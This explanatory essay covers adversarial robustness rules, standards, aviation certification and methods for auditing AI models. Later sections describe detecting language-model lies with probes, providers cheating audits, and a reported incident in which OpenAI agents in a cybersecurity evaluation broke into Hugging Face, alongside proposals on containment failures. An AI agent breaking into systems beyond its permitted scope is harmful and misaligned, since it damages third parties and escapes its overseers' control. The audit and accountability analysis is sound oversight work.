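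NIST sees value in attacking a model before release, because fixing the flaws this exposes can make an attack require more resources than most attackers will commit. But it advises organisations that they may need other safeguards, and leaves each to decide how much risk to accept. Its guidance is voluntary and creates no legal requirement or defence.

### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these threats:

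- tampering with training data;
- tampering with pre-trained components;
- inputs designed to make the model err, which the Act calls "adversarial examples or model evasion";
- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model.

Researchers usually treat adversarial examples as a robustness problem, but the EU AI Act covers them under cybersecurity. In Article 15(4), "robustness" means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A provider could therefore show that a system is robust in the Act's sense without attacking it, but would still have to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15(5).

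Article 15(5) sets no perturbation budget and no minimum robust accuracy. It requires only that the measures suit the circumstances and the risks.

The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed fields such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Enforcement of Article 15(5) therefore can't have improved any product yet, though some companies may be preparing for it.

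### The draft European standard

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are preparing a standard for Article 15(5), prEN 18282. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), follows the Act closely. Chapter 10 has a clause for each of the five threats, and each clause is divided according to the Act's verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Chapter 11 covers testing.

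The table matches the headings most relevant to adversarial examples with the corresponding ideas in research.

| Clause | Heading | Corresponding idea in research |
|---|---|---|
| 10.3.2 | Prevent | Making a model harder to fool, for example by adversarial training |
| 10.3.3 | Detect | Recognising adversarial inputs, or attempts to find them |
| 11.5.2 | Identification of relevant adversarial attacks | What the attacker wants and can change |
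| 11.5.3 | Test design and execution | Choosing and running the attacks |
| 11.5.4 | Attacker knowledge assumptions | White-box or black-box access |
| 11.9 | Acceptance criteria | The result that counts as a pass |

Together, clauses 11.5.2 and 11.5.4 cover most of a threat model. If providers have to state what they assume the attacker knows, they will find it harder to present a good result against black-box attacks as protection against all attackers.

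Detection may be the hardest of the Act's five requirements to meet. NIST cites a finding by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. But CEN-CENELEC define detection more broadly, to include monitoring the system's behaviour, so an operator who can't recognise a single altered picture may still notice a user who submits thousands of nearly identical ones.

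The freely published part of the draft, which covers the introduction, scope and definitions, sets no numerical threshold. According to the scope, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, so any numbers would have to be in the later clauses, which are for sale. Clause 11.9, on acceptance criteria, shares a single page with three other clauses, which leaves room for one general limit but not for a set of limits for different products and attacks. A general limit is also unlikely, because the appropriate level of security, according to the introduction, depends on each system's purpose and surroundings.

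CEN-CENELEC state that the standard doesn't guarantee protection against all attacks. A provider that can't reasonably use one technique may choose another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. Some flexibility is sensible, since a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel can't be applied to software that ranks job applications. But if the standard contains no numbers, providers will be able to choose both the test and the pass mark, and the result will depend on whether anyone competent checks their reasons.

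The draft also defines an adversarial example more narrowly than the Act, which covers any input designed to cause a mistake, as Gilmer and colleagues proposed. The draft requires "a small perturbation" and gives the example of artificial noise patterns that mislead image recognition.

Real attackers often make larger changes. NIST reports that ID.me, a face-recognition service used by several US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or submitted deepfakes and pictures of others. Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made them by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring.

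A mask over a face is not a small perturbation, but the draft's separate definition of "model evasion" could cover it, since that term includes any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs. A provider that relied on the narrower definition could still test only faint noise and miss the methods fraudsters use.

The draft is not yet a harmonised standard under the AI Act, according to CEN's June catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A twelve-week ballot on it began on 7 May 2026, according to Serbia's standards body (ISS, 2026). The draft can give providers a presumption of compliance only after the standards bodies adopt a final version and the European Commission cites that version in the Official Journal.

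In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked for more transparency in standard-making. The draft standard may largely determine what Article 15(5) requires in practice, but readers have to pay to see its testing clauses. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German listing, gives a price of at least €149.80.

### Standards for testing methods

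Other standards, such as the international ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, describe how to carry out the tests. Part 1 (2021) is an overview. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, including how to choose and apply them to prove properties such as stability, which means that the output stays the same or nearly the same throughout a stated set of inputs. Part 3, still a draft, covers statistical methods, which use samples to estimate how a system will behave.

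A single rare error would make a formal proof of stability impossible, but a statistical test would probably miss it. Passing the statistical test may be enough for random camera noise, but not for a deliberate attacker.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, a July 2024 report from the European standards body ETSI, names particular attacks and sorts them by whether the tester needs full knowledge of the model or none. They include Carlini and Wagner's attack and two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, FAB and Square. The list helps a test laboratory get started but, like AutoAttack, cannot replace an adaptive attack.

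A project listed by BSI, the British standards body, applies measures from research papers to the evaluation of image-recognition products. It grades attacks by the knowledge of the model, computing time and number of queries they require, and by how noticeable the change is. These grades feed into four levels of "attack potential", which evaluators can adapt to existing regulations. For a personal product with little at stake, a laboratory would concentrate on black-box attacks by people who know little about the model.

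Grading attacks by the resources they require lets a laboratory match its tests to the likely attacker, but the grades can become outdated. NIST notes that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than a thousand queries. If someone publishes an attack that requires fewer resources, a product's rating may become too high even though the product hasn't changed.

### What aviation regulators ask for

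Aviation regulators approve safety-critical software before it flies, so they have had to work out in detail what evidence to require for a neural network. The European Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but most of the Act does not apply to aircraft directly.

Developers of conventional aviation software follow a V-shaped process. They break the requirements down step by step until they can write the code, then test each level of the result against its requirements. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe how EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, extended this to a W-shaped process with extra stages for training a model and verifying what it has learned. Under EASA's 2024 concept paper, an applicant has to:

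- show that the trained model meets its requirements, and check it again in the form in which it will run;
- give a numerical bound on how much worse the model may do on new data than on its training data;
- show that its behaviour is stable and robust in all the conditions it is meant for, including rare ones.

EASA accepts that theoretical bounds on performance on new data are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. It also considers statistical testing alone insufficient, because no finite set of tests can cover a very large range of inputs.

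In November 2025, EASA began turning this guidance into regulation with a proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07. It planned a follow-up in 2026 to apply the general provisions to specific fields of aviation. It has also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance from machine learning to AI in general.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said in a 2024 roadmap that it wants to begin with lower-risk uses of AI, learn from them and rely on industry standards where possible. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are jointly preparing one for AI, AS6983.

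Machine learning has so far fitted existing aviation procedures only in less critical roles. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have demonstrated compatibility up to design assurance level C for selected uses, such as recognising runway signs. The scale runs from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic. Standard verification methods are insufficient for systems above level C.

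### A network with a table of corrections

Collision avoidance is one of those more critical uses, because wrong advice could steer one aircraft towards another. The tables of advice for the new ACAS X systems are too large for today's flight computers, and the neural networks that can replace them make mistakes. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the early ACAS Xu networks, but they did not prove that the networks always agreed with the table.

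Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center use a hybrid called a Safety Net to remove the mistakes. They tested it on two simplified, open-source systems, one that advises pilots to turn and the other to climb or descend.

1. Train small networks on every entry in the original table.
2. Run the networks on every entry and compare their advice with the table's.
3. Wherever they differ, store the correct advice in a second, smaller table.
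4. In flight, round the measured situation to the nearest entry. If the small table contains that entry, use its advice. Otherwise, use the network's.

At every entry, either the network is right or the small table corrects it, so the combined system always agrees with the original. This holds without any bounds on the network or assumptions about how well it learned. A worse network would only need a larger table of corrections.

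| | Turning | Climbing and descending |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries in the original table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Entries to correct, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare the combined sizes, 4.8 and 222.8 MiB, with the 4 GiB or more that ACAS X would need as a table, but ACAS X is much larger than either system they tested. Storing the advice for every entry at one byte each would take only about 2 MiB for turning and 35 MiB for climbing and descending, less than the Safety Nets themselves.

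A more compact format would shrink the larger Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB, but the plain list could also shrink, to about 17 MiB, if each byte held two pieces of advice. The experiment therefore establishes the guarantee but does not show that the method saves memory. The full ACAS Xu would have around 1.2 billion entries for each network, compared with about 54,000 in the turning system. Nobody yet knows how many corrections the full system would need.

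### Between the grid points

The guarantee covers only the situations listed in the table, which form a grid. In the turning system, 41 values cover the full circle of directions to the other aircraft, on average 9 degrees apart. A real aircraft can be more than 4 degrees from the nearest value. The Safety Net then gives the correct advice for the grid point, which may differ from the best advice for the actual position. The original systems reduce this problem by interpolating, or blending the scores of neighbouring entries.

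An earlier Safety Net, published by Damour and colleagues in 2021, covered the space between grid points. They divided this space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check that the network's possible advice throughout each box was consistent with the table. If a verifier couldn't confirm this, they stored the table's advice for the whole box. One of the verifiers was Reluplex, so research on fooling image classifiers contributed indirectly to this guarantee. But the check covered only one speed for each aircraft and one value for the time until their closest approach. The newer version covers every time value in both systems, but only at the grid points.

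Neither version protects against false inputs. The German design assumes that both aircraft broadcast their positions by radio. If someone forged a broadcast, the Safety Net would give the correct advice for the forged position. Its guarantee also defines correct advice as the advice in the original table, so any error in the table would carry over.

Christensen and colleagues argue that exhaustive checking meets several of EASA's objectives, including the numerical bound on errors, which is zero at the grid points. This is their reading of the guidance, not a decision by EASA. The method also needs a complete table of correct answers, which few AI systems have. Nobody can list and correctly label every picture a car's camera might take. Developers of such systems must rely on attacks, statistical estimates and proofs about small regions.

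### One version at one time

Product certification applies to the version the assessor examined. The FAA's roadmap therefore distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. An assessor can examine learned AI much like other software, but findings about learning AI may no longer hold after its next update. Retraining causes the same difficulty. A retrained Safety Net, for example, needs a new table of corrections because the new network makes different mistakes.

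A robustness finding can also be overturned without any change to the product. Researchers disproved the claimed robustness of thermometer encoding, for example, by finding a better attack. If an assessor had approved a product because of that claim, the approval would have rested on a false belief from the start.

Such cases are a reason to keep monitoring and updating systems, as NIST recommended in June 2026. prEN 18282 also seems to provide for repeated tests, since one clause covers "life cycle triggers" for testing.

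The AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. A newly published attack does not trigger this rule because it does not change the system. Noticing the attack and acting on it falls under providers' separate duty to monitor their systems after selling them.

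## What outside auditors need in order to test a system

The draft European standard may let companies choose their own robustness tests and pass marks. An outside auditor can check the result if the company gives enough access and the tested model is the one its customers use.

An attack becomes an audit test when the auditor defines failure beforehand and reports how hard they searched for it.

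1. State the property, for example that the label stays the same on each of a thousand chosen pictures.
2. State the perturbation budget, such as 8/255 per pixel value, or for a chatbot the number of attempts allowed.
3. State the level of access.
4. Search for violations, using attacks adapted to the system's defences.
5. Report every violation found, along with the attacks used, the number of steps and queries, and the computing time.

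Anyone who can query the model can confirm a reported violation by running the same input again. When an audit finds no violations, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. The search could be anything from an afternoon of typing prompts by hand to a million gradient steps. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) therefore calls for auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used.

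### Levels of access

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen inputs | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, use attacks that need no gradient, try adversarial examples built on another model |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | Also use those values to guide an attack |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and gradients | Also run gradient attacks such as PGD, alter the internal activity directly, study how the model works, retrain it |
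| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, the company's own test results | Examine data and methods, aim tests at likely weak points |

Outside-the-box access can accompany any of the other levels. By itself, it doesn't let an auditor attack anything.

Proofs of robustness mostly require white-box access, since a verifier such as α,β-CROWN computes its bounds from the model's weights. Randomised smoothing needs only the model's outputs, but an auditor who uses it by sending noisy pictures to an ordinary classifier gets a certificate for a smoothed version of that classifier, not for the one the company sells.

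Auditors who can only send queries have to guess which inputs matter, because they cannot compute the model's gradient directly as a white-box auditor can. They can work around this by estimating the gradient from many queries, or by building adversarial examples on an open model and hoping that these also work on the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models in this way.

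An auditor who can only query a system also can't tell which part of it stopped an attack. If a filter blocks a harmful request, the auditor doesn't learn whether the model behind it would have answered. The model may also retain abilities that its developer trained it not to show. Retraining it on a few harmful examples can make it show them again, so an auditor who is allowed to retrain the model can find out what would happen if its weights leaked.

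Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or model weights. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs the auditor's programs on the model without letting anyone copy the model. Such an interface allows nearly every white-box test. Alternatively, auditors could work at the company's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. How much access an auditor gets depends on the contract with the company.

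### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose an auditor sends n independent random inputs and none of them causes a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, so a service that handles a million requests a day could fail about a thousand times a day. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million takes three million tests without a failure. Like Levy and Perl's bound, this one holds only if future inputs resemble the tested ones.

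Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so random tests can miss failures that an attacker would find. The linear cat classifier described earlier scores one picture at +2.4. If an auditor shifts every pixel value by 8/255, up or down at random, the chance that the score falls below zero is less than 1 in 10¹⁶⁵, by Hoeffding's inequality. No feasible number of random tests would be likely to find a failure. The fast gradient sign method lowers the score by 4.8 and changes the label on the first attempt. Once attackers find a failure, they can repeat it as often as they like, however rare it is in ordinary use.

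### Trading access for data and computing

Auditors and companies argue mainly about access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that whether more data or computing could make up for a lack of access depended on the auditing task. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do these tasks, and varied the information available to each probe, the number of examples and the number of parameters.

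One job was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 1,650 small classifiers, larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was large enough to use them. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is unsurprising because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, and an auditor can see those without special access.

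Access mattered far more when the probe had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they rated a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes given only the predictions stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08, its last hidden layer 0.06 and its first hidden layer another 0.05.

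For the third job, the probes had to recognise lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer was worth more than a great deal of extra data:

| What the probe saw | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so a company might be able to satisfy this kind of auditor by giving access to one layer and keeping the rest closed. But the probes were trained on only one kind of lie, told on instruction. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind and only 0.67 on others, and more access or more data sometimes lowered the score on other lies. An auditor therefore can't assume that a lie detector that works in the laboratory will also detect the lies that matter in an audit.

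Goyal and colleagues sensibly conclude that rules on audits should specify access, data and compute together for each purpose. But their results don't show how much more of one would make up for less of another in robustness tests. None of their three tasks involved searching for the worst input, and they measured compute by the size of the probe rather than the effort spent on an attack. The probes also learned from labelled examples that a real auditor may not have.

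### Questions the auditor can already answer

Researchers have shown that companies can game audits by treating auditors differently from ordinary users. Proposed remedies give the auditor something to check the company's answers against. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, including two on fairness audits.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the auditor a private set of cases with known correct answers. The auditor uses the company's replies to measure fairness and accuracy. A company that alters its replies to look fair will usually get more of them wrong, and the auditor becomes suspicious if the error rate exceeds a threshold.

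Auditors have to keep their test cases private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows what the auditor expects can always find replies that look both fair and honest. They also assume that an honest company's model never exceeds the error threshold, so the auditor needs a good idea of how accurate such a model should be.

In simulated audits on photographs of celebrities and US census data, a company could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups if the auditor did not check accuracy. With the accuracy check, how much it could hide depended on the difficulty of the task. When the model had to recognise whether a person was smiling, the difference a company could hide shrank towards zero as the audit grew. In the other three set-ups, a company could still hide some of the difference even with 5,000 queries. When even good models make many mistakes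 on a task, the auditor has to tolerate that many, so altered replies can pass for ordinary errors.

### A second source of data

Another remedy is to compare the answers a company gives the auditor with those it gives its users. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026), the auditor queries the company's official audit interface and collects answers from the public one.

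The two sources rarely match exactly. For example, a hiring company's audit interface might have a gender field, while its public website accepts only a CV. The auditor then has to infer gender from first names. If the method is right 94.2% of the time, an honest company will show mismatches in about 5.8% of cases, or roughly 7 in 127. The auditor accuses the company only if there are significantly more mismatches than that.

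In a simulation with census data, a company with a biased model altered enough answers on the audit interface to pass a common legal test of fairness. An auditor with 750 queries detected this 70% of the time by cross-checking 127 of them, and every time by cross-checking about 340. The exact numbers are doubtful, because according to the paper's own formula, 127 cross-checks should make detection almost certain. The principle is still sound, since altering answers only for the auditor makes them differ from the ones users get.

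The method assumes the company doesn't also recognise the auditor on the public interface, so auditors may need to disguise their visits. They also have to measure the accuracy of their matching method using independent sources, such as a national census, because a company that supplies this figure can overstate the expected number of mismatches and pass off its alterations as noise.

An auditor testing robustness could send the same altered picture through both interfaces, without having to infer anything. With a chatbot, the two responses could differ even if no one were being dishonest, because many chatbots choose their words partly at random.

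### Proving which model answered

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how cryptography can tie an audit to a particular model without revealing the weights.

1. The company publishes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly differ for any other weights.
2. It runs the model on the test inputs and produces a zero-knowledge proof for each answer. The proof shows that a model with that hash gave the answer, and reveals nothing else about the weights.
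3. It publishes the test results with the proofs.
4. Later, a user who doubts an answer can challenge the company to prove that a model with the same hash produced it.

The company can answer users immediately and compute the proofs afterwards. South and colleagues demonstrated this on small models, including a language model. The procedure relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and doesn't require anyone to trust the company.

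*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the proofs to training, so that a company can also prove which data it used. Checking whether a small film-recommendation model was suppressing a film cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision required. Testing how that model would have behaved with different training inputs cost $8,456, because the company had to prove the training twice. These proofs reveal the model's general design and do not protect against tampering with the training data.

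Large models are the main difficulty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a proof can take hundreds of seconds per query for a model with billions of parameters. In the paper's method, the company commits to a record of the whole computation and then reveals a few randomly chosen parts of it. This cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds, but assumes that a substitute model would leave a recognisably different record.

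*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to catch providers who save money by secretly running a smaller model or doing the arithmetic less precisely. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for a proof only after getting the answer. To save effort, only a random sample of answers is proved. The proof shows how far the probabilities behind the answer differ from those of the promised model. Some difference is normal because of rounding.

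In tests on four open language models, the check detected a smaller substitute model in at least 42% of individual answers, but detected less precise arithmetic in as few as 1.3%. Even a 1% detection rate is enough if the provider cheats often. If it cheats on a tenth of requests, each query has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it, so by the 3/n rule about 3,000 queries give a 95% chance of at least one detection. If it cheats on only one request in 100,000, the auditor needs about 30 million queries. Guo and colleagues therefore assume that the provider cheats for profit and does so on at least 10% of requests. A provider that switched models only for a few sensitive questions would probably go undetected.

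Recording the data needed for later proofs slowed the service by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary answer, although the prototype ran the check inside a trusted execution environment instead of using zero-knowledge proofs. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such hardware for the entire audit. The company loads its encrypted model into the sealed environment, and the auditor loads encrypted tests. The hardware then signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the tests to the result. When a user later queries the model, the hardware can sign the answer in the same way, so the user knows it came from the audited model.

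With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), about 48 times the $0.12 for an ordinary graphics card. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times covers only the move from a graphics card to an ordinary processor, without the sealed environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics cards with the same protection could reduce the overhead to about five times. Users also have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have broken into sealed environments of this kind before.

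Proof of identity covers only what the company has committed to. A hash of the weights doesn't show whether the company has since removed a filter or changed the model's standing instructions, so the commitment has to include the filters and instructions too. Proof of identity also doesn't improve the tests. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a bank proves that its credit scores come from an approved model. Before issuing a certificate, the auditor still has to check where the approved inputs came from and whether the proven statement is the one the regulator asked for.

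## Whether exposing a flaw makes anyone answer for it

Cryptographic proofs can show which model produced a wrong output, but they don't oblige anyone to answer for it. Accountability in Bovens's sense needs an actor, a forum that can judge the actor, and possible consequences. When researchers publish an attack on a commercial product, the actor is usually the company that sells it, but the forum and the consequences are harder to find.

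### What a published attack can do

Anyone with the product can repeat a published attack, so the vendor cannot easily dismiss it. The Cylance bypass, for example, led BlackBerry to explain the flaw publicly and patch it. CERT/CC partly served as a forum by questioning the fix, but it could not penalise BlackBerry. The company's main risk was losing customers.

A published attack also makes later failures easier to foresee, which matters in negligence law. Courts don't expect companies to guard against dangers that no reasonable person would have anticipated. American courts sometimes apply a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a defendant was careless if

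B < P · L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. Suppose a bank uses face recognition to approve large transfers. One successful fraud would cost $10 million, and a second identity check that would stop it costs $200,000 a year. If the bank reasonably puts the chance of such a fraud at 0.1% a year, the expected loss is $10,000 and it can do without the second check. If researchers then publish a cheap way to fool the software, a reasonable estimate might rise to 5%. The expected loss is now $500,000, and omitting the check looks careless.

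The bank might reply that nobody knows how to make face recognition fully robust. That would excuse the bank for not buying a perfect model, but not for leaving out the second check. Still, negligence law normally helps only people who have suffered harm, so a researcher who has fooled the software in a laboratory has no claim against the bank under the formula.

Regulators can act before a flaw causes harm, and they can use attack research to set specific requirements. Once Article 15 of the EU AI Act takes effect, national authorities will be able to fine companies that break its rules on adversarial examples up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

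### Penalties without a victim

No well-known penalty or finding of liability has resulted from a published adversarial example alone. The nearest precedents are actions by the US Federal Trade Commission against companies that made false or unsupported claims about their products.

In 2014, the FTC acted against Fandango, which sells cinema tickets, and Credit Karma, which provides credit scores. Both had told users their phone apps were secure, but had switched off a check that stops an eavesdropper from posing as the company's server. A security researcher had tried to warn Fandango through its customer-service form, but an automated system misclassified the message as a password request. The FTC did not need to show that anyone had stolen data. Both companies settled and agreed to outside security assessments every two years for 20 years.

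That flaw was in ordinary software, but a later case concerned a claim of robustness. IntelliVision had advertised that a photo or video could not trick its face-recognition software. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this and for its claim that the software was free of racial and gender bias. IntelliVision settled and may no longer make such claims without reliable testing. The FTC did not have to show that such a trick worked, because the company had to have evidence for what it advertised.

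The FTC had more trouble when it relied only on the risk of harm. In 2017, it accused D-Link of leaving its routers and cameras open to attackers. A federal judge dismissed the charge that this was unfair to consumers, because the agency had not identified anyone who had been harmed. Some charges about misleading advertising survived, and D-Link agreed to a security programme in 2019 without a finding of liability.

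Together, these cases suggest that a published attack has the most legal force against a company that has promised too much. One photograph can disprove the claim that no photograph can fool a product, but a claim of "industry-leading protection" is hard to refute. This gives companies a reason to keep their claims vague, whereas Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make verifiable ones. Unless a regulator or customer insists on specific claims, punishing false ones may lead companies to make fewer specific claims.

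### After an actual break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

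The suit has all three of Bovens's elements. OpenAI has to explain itself to a court, and the court can impose consequences if the state proves its case. But nobody had fooled the agents with an altered input, so the suit does not show adversarial-example research leading to accountability. It also came after agents had broken into another organisation's systems, whereas a laboratory demonstration usually injures nobody. Published experiments could still support such a case if they showed, before the incident, that similar agents could get past similar safeguards. OpenAI could answer that a general warning did not make this particular attack foreseeable.

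In October 2026, 420 scientists, including Battista Biggio, a pioneer of research on adversarial examples, signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The signatories want developers to keep models with hacking abilities disconnected from the internet by default. They also propose an international body that would set standards and record containment failures, which occur when a model escapes the environment meant to confine it. Companies would have to report these failures to the body, which would eventually make them public "for both learning and accountability purposes".

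Compulsory reports would fill some of the gaps in today's voluntary incident records. But the scientists do not propose a penalty for companies that fail to report, or explain what the body could do about a company with a poor record. Their proposal also covers only containment failures, so a company would not have to report that someone had fooled its spam filter or published a jailbreak for its chatbot.

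### What can happen to the researcher

The person who finds an attack can also face consequences for publishing it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on computer misuse, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to use a database does not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The ruling helps researchers who test a chatbot through an ordinary account, but the court left open whether contractual limits, such as a company's terms of service, can restrict authorisation.

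In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing. It also covers only work on security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racist answers or dangerous advice.

US copyright law adds another risk, because it forbids bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers already had an exemption, and supporters of AI red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) asked for another to cover research on bias and other harmful output. The Copyright Office advised against it, and the Librarian of Congress followed that advice in October 2024. The Office accepted that the research was valuable, but concluded that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. A copyright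 exemption would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

Longpre and colleagues had proposed a remedy for that earlier in 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They found that companies' terms of service and enforcement made researchers fear lawsuits and account bans, because a safety test often requires the very prompts that the terms forbid. They asked companies for two promises:

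- not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws;
- not to suspend these people's accounts for it.

One objection is that a criminal could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, and that people who lost their accounts could have the decision reviewed. Some companies already ran access programmes for researchers but chose who could join. A safe harbour would also protect critics the companies would not have invited.

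*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal by Longpre and colleagues, called for a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security flaws, and a centre that passes reports to every affected company. The centre matters because attacks often carry over from one model to another, so a researcher who warns only one company may leave the others exposed when the attack becomes public.

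Parts of these proposals have since become practice. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit not to retaliate legally or technically against outside evaluators they give access to, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure procedure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research that its customers can adopt. Both measures make it safer to expose a flaw, but neither makes a company answer for it.

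### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators mostly study whether models behave as intended and how fast AI is speeding up AI research. But their contracts show what may happen to any damaging finding, including a successful attack.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company wanted to be publicly accountable while keeping some information from malicious actors and competitors, so it asked evaluators to study the confidential material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the terms on which METR may do so.

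OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce described its own conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research described its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
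| Size of the project | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, plus selected tests and records | Agreed models, training data and records |
| Who publishes | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
| What the company may have removed | Material in preset categories; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
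| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions | How removals affected the conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask for publication to be delayed. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will study at least one. Under a restriction quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research can use what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

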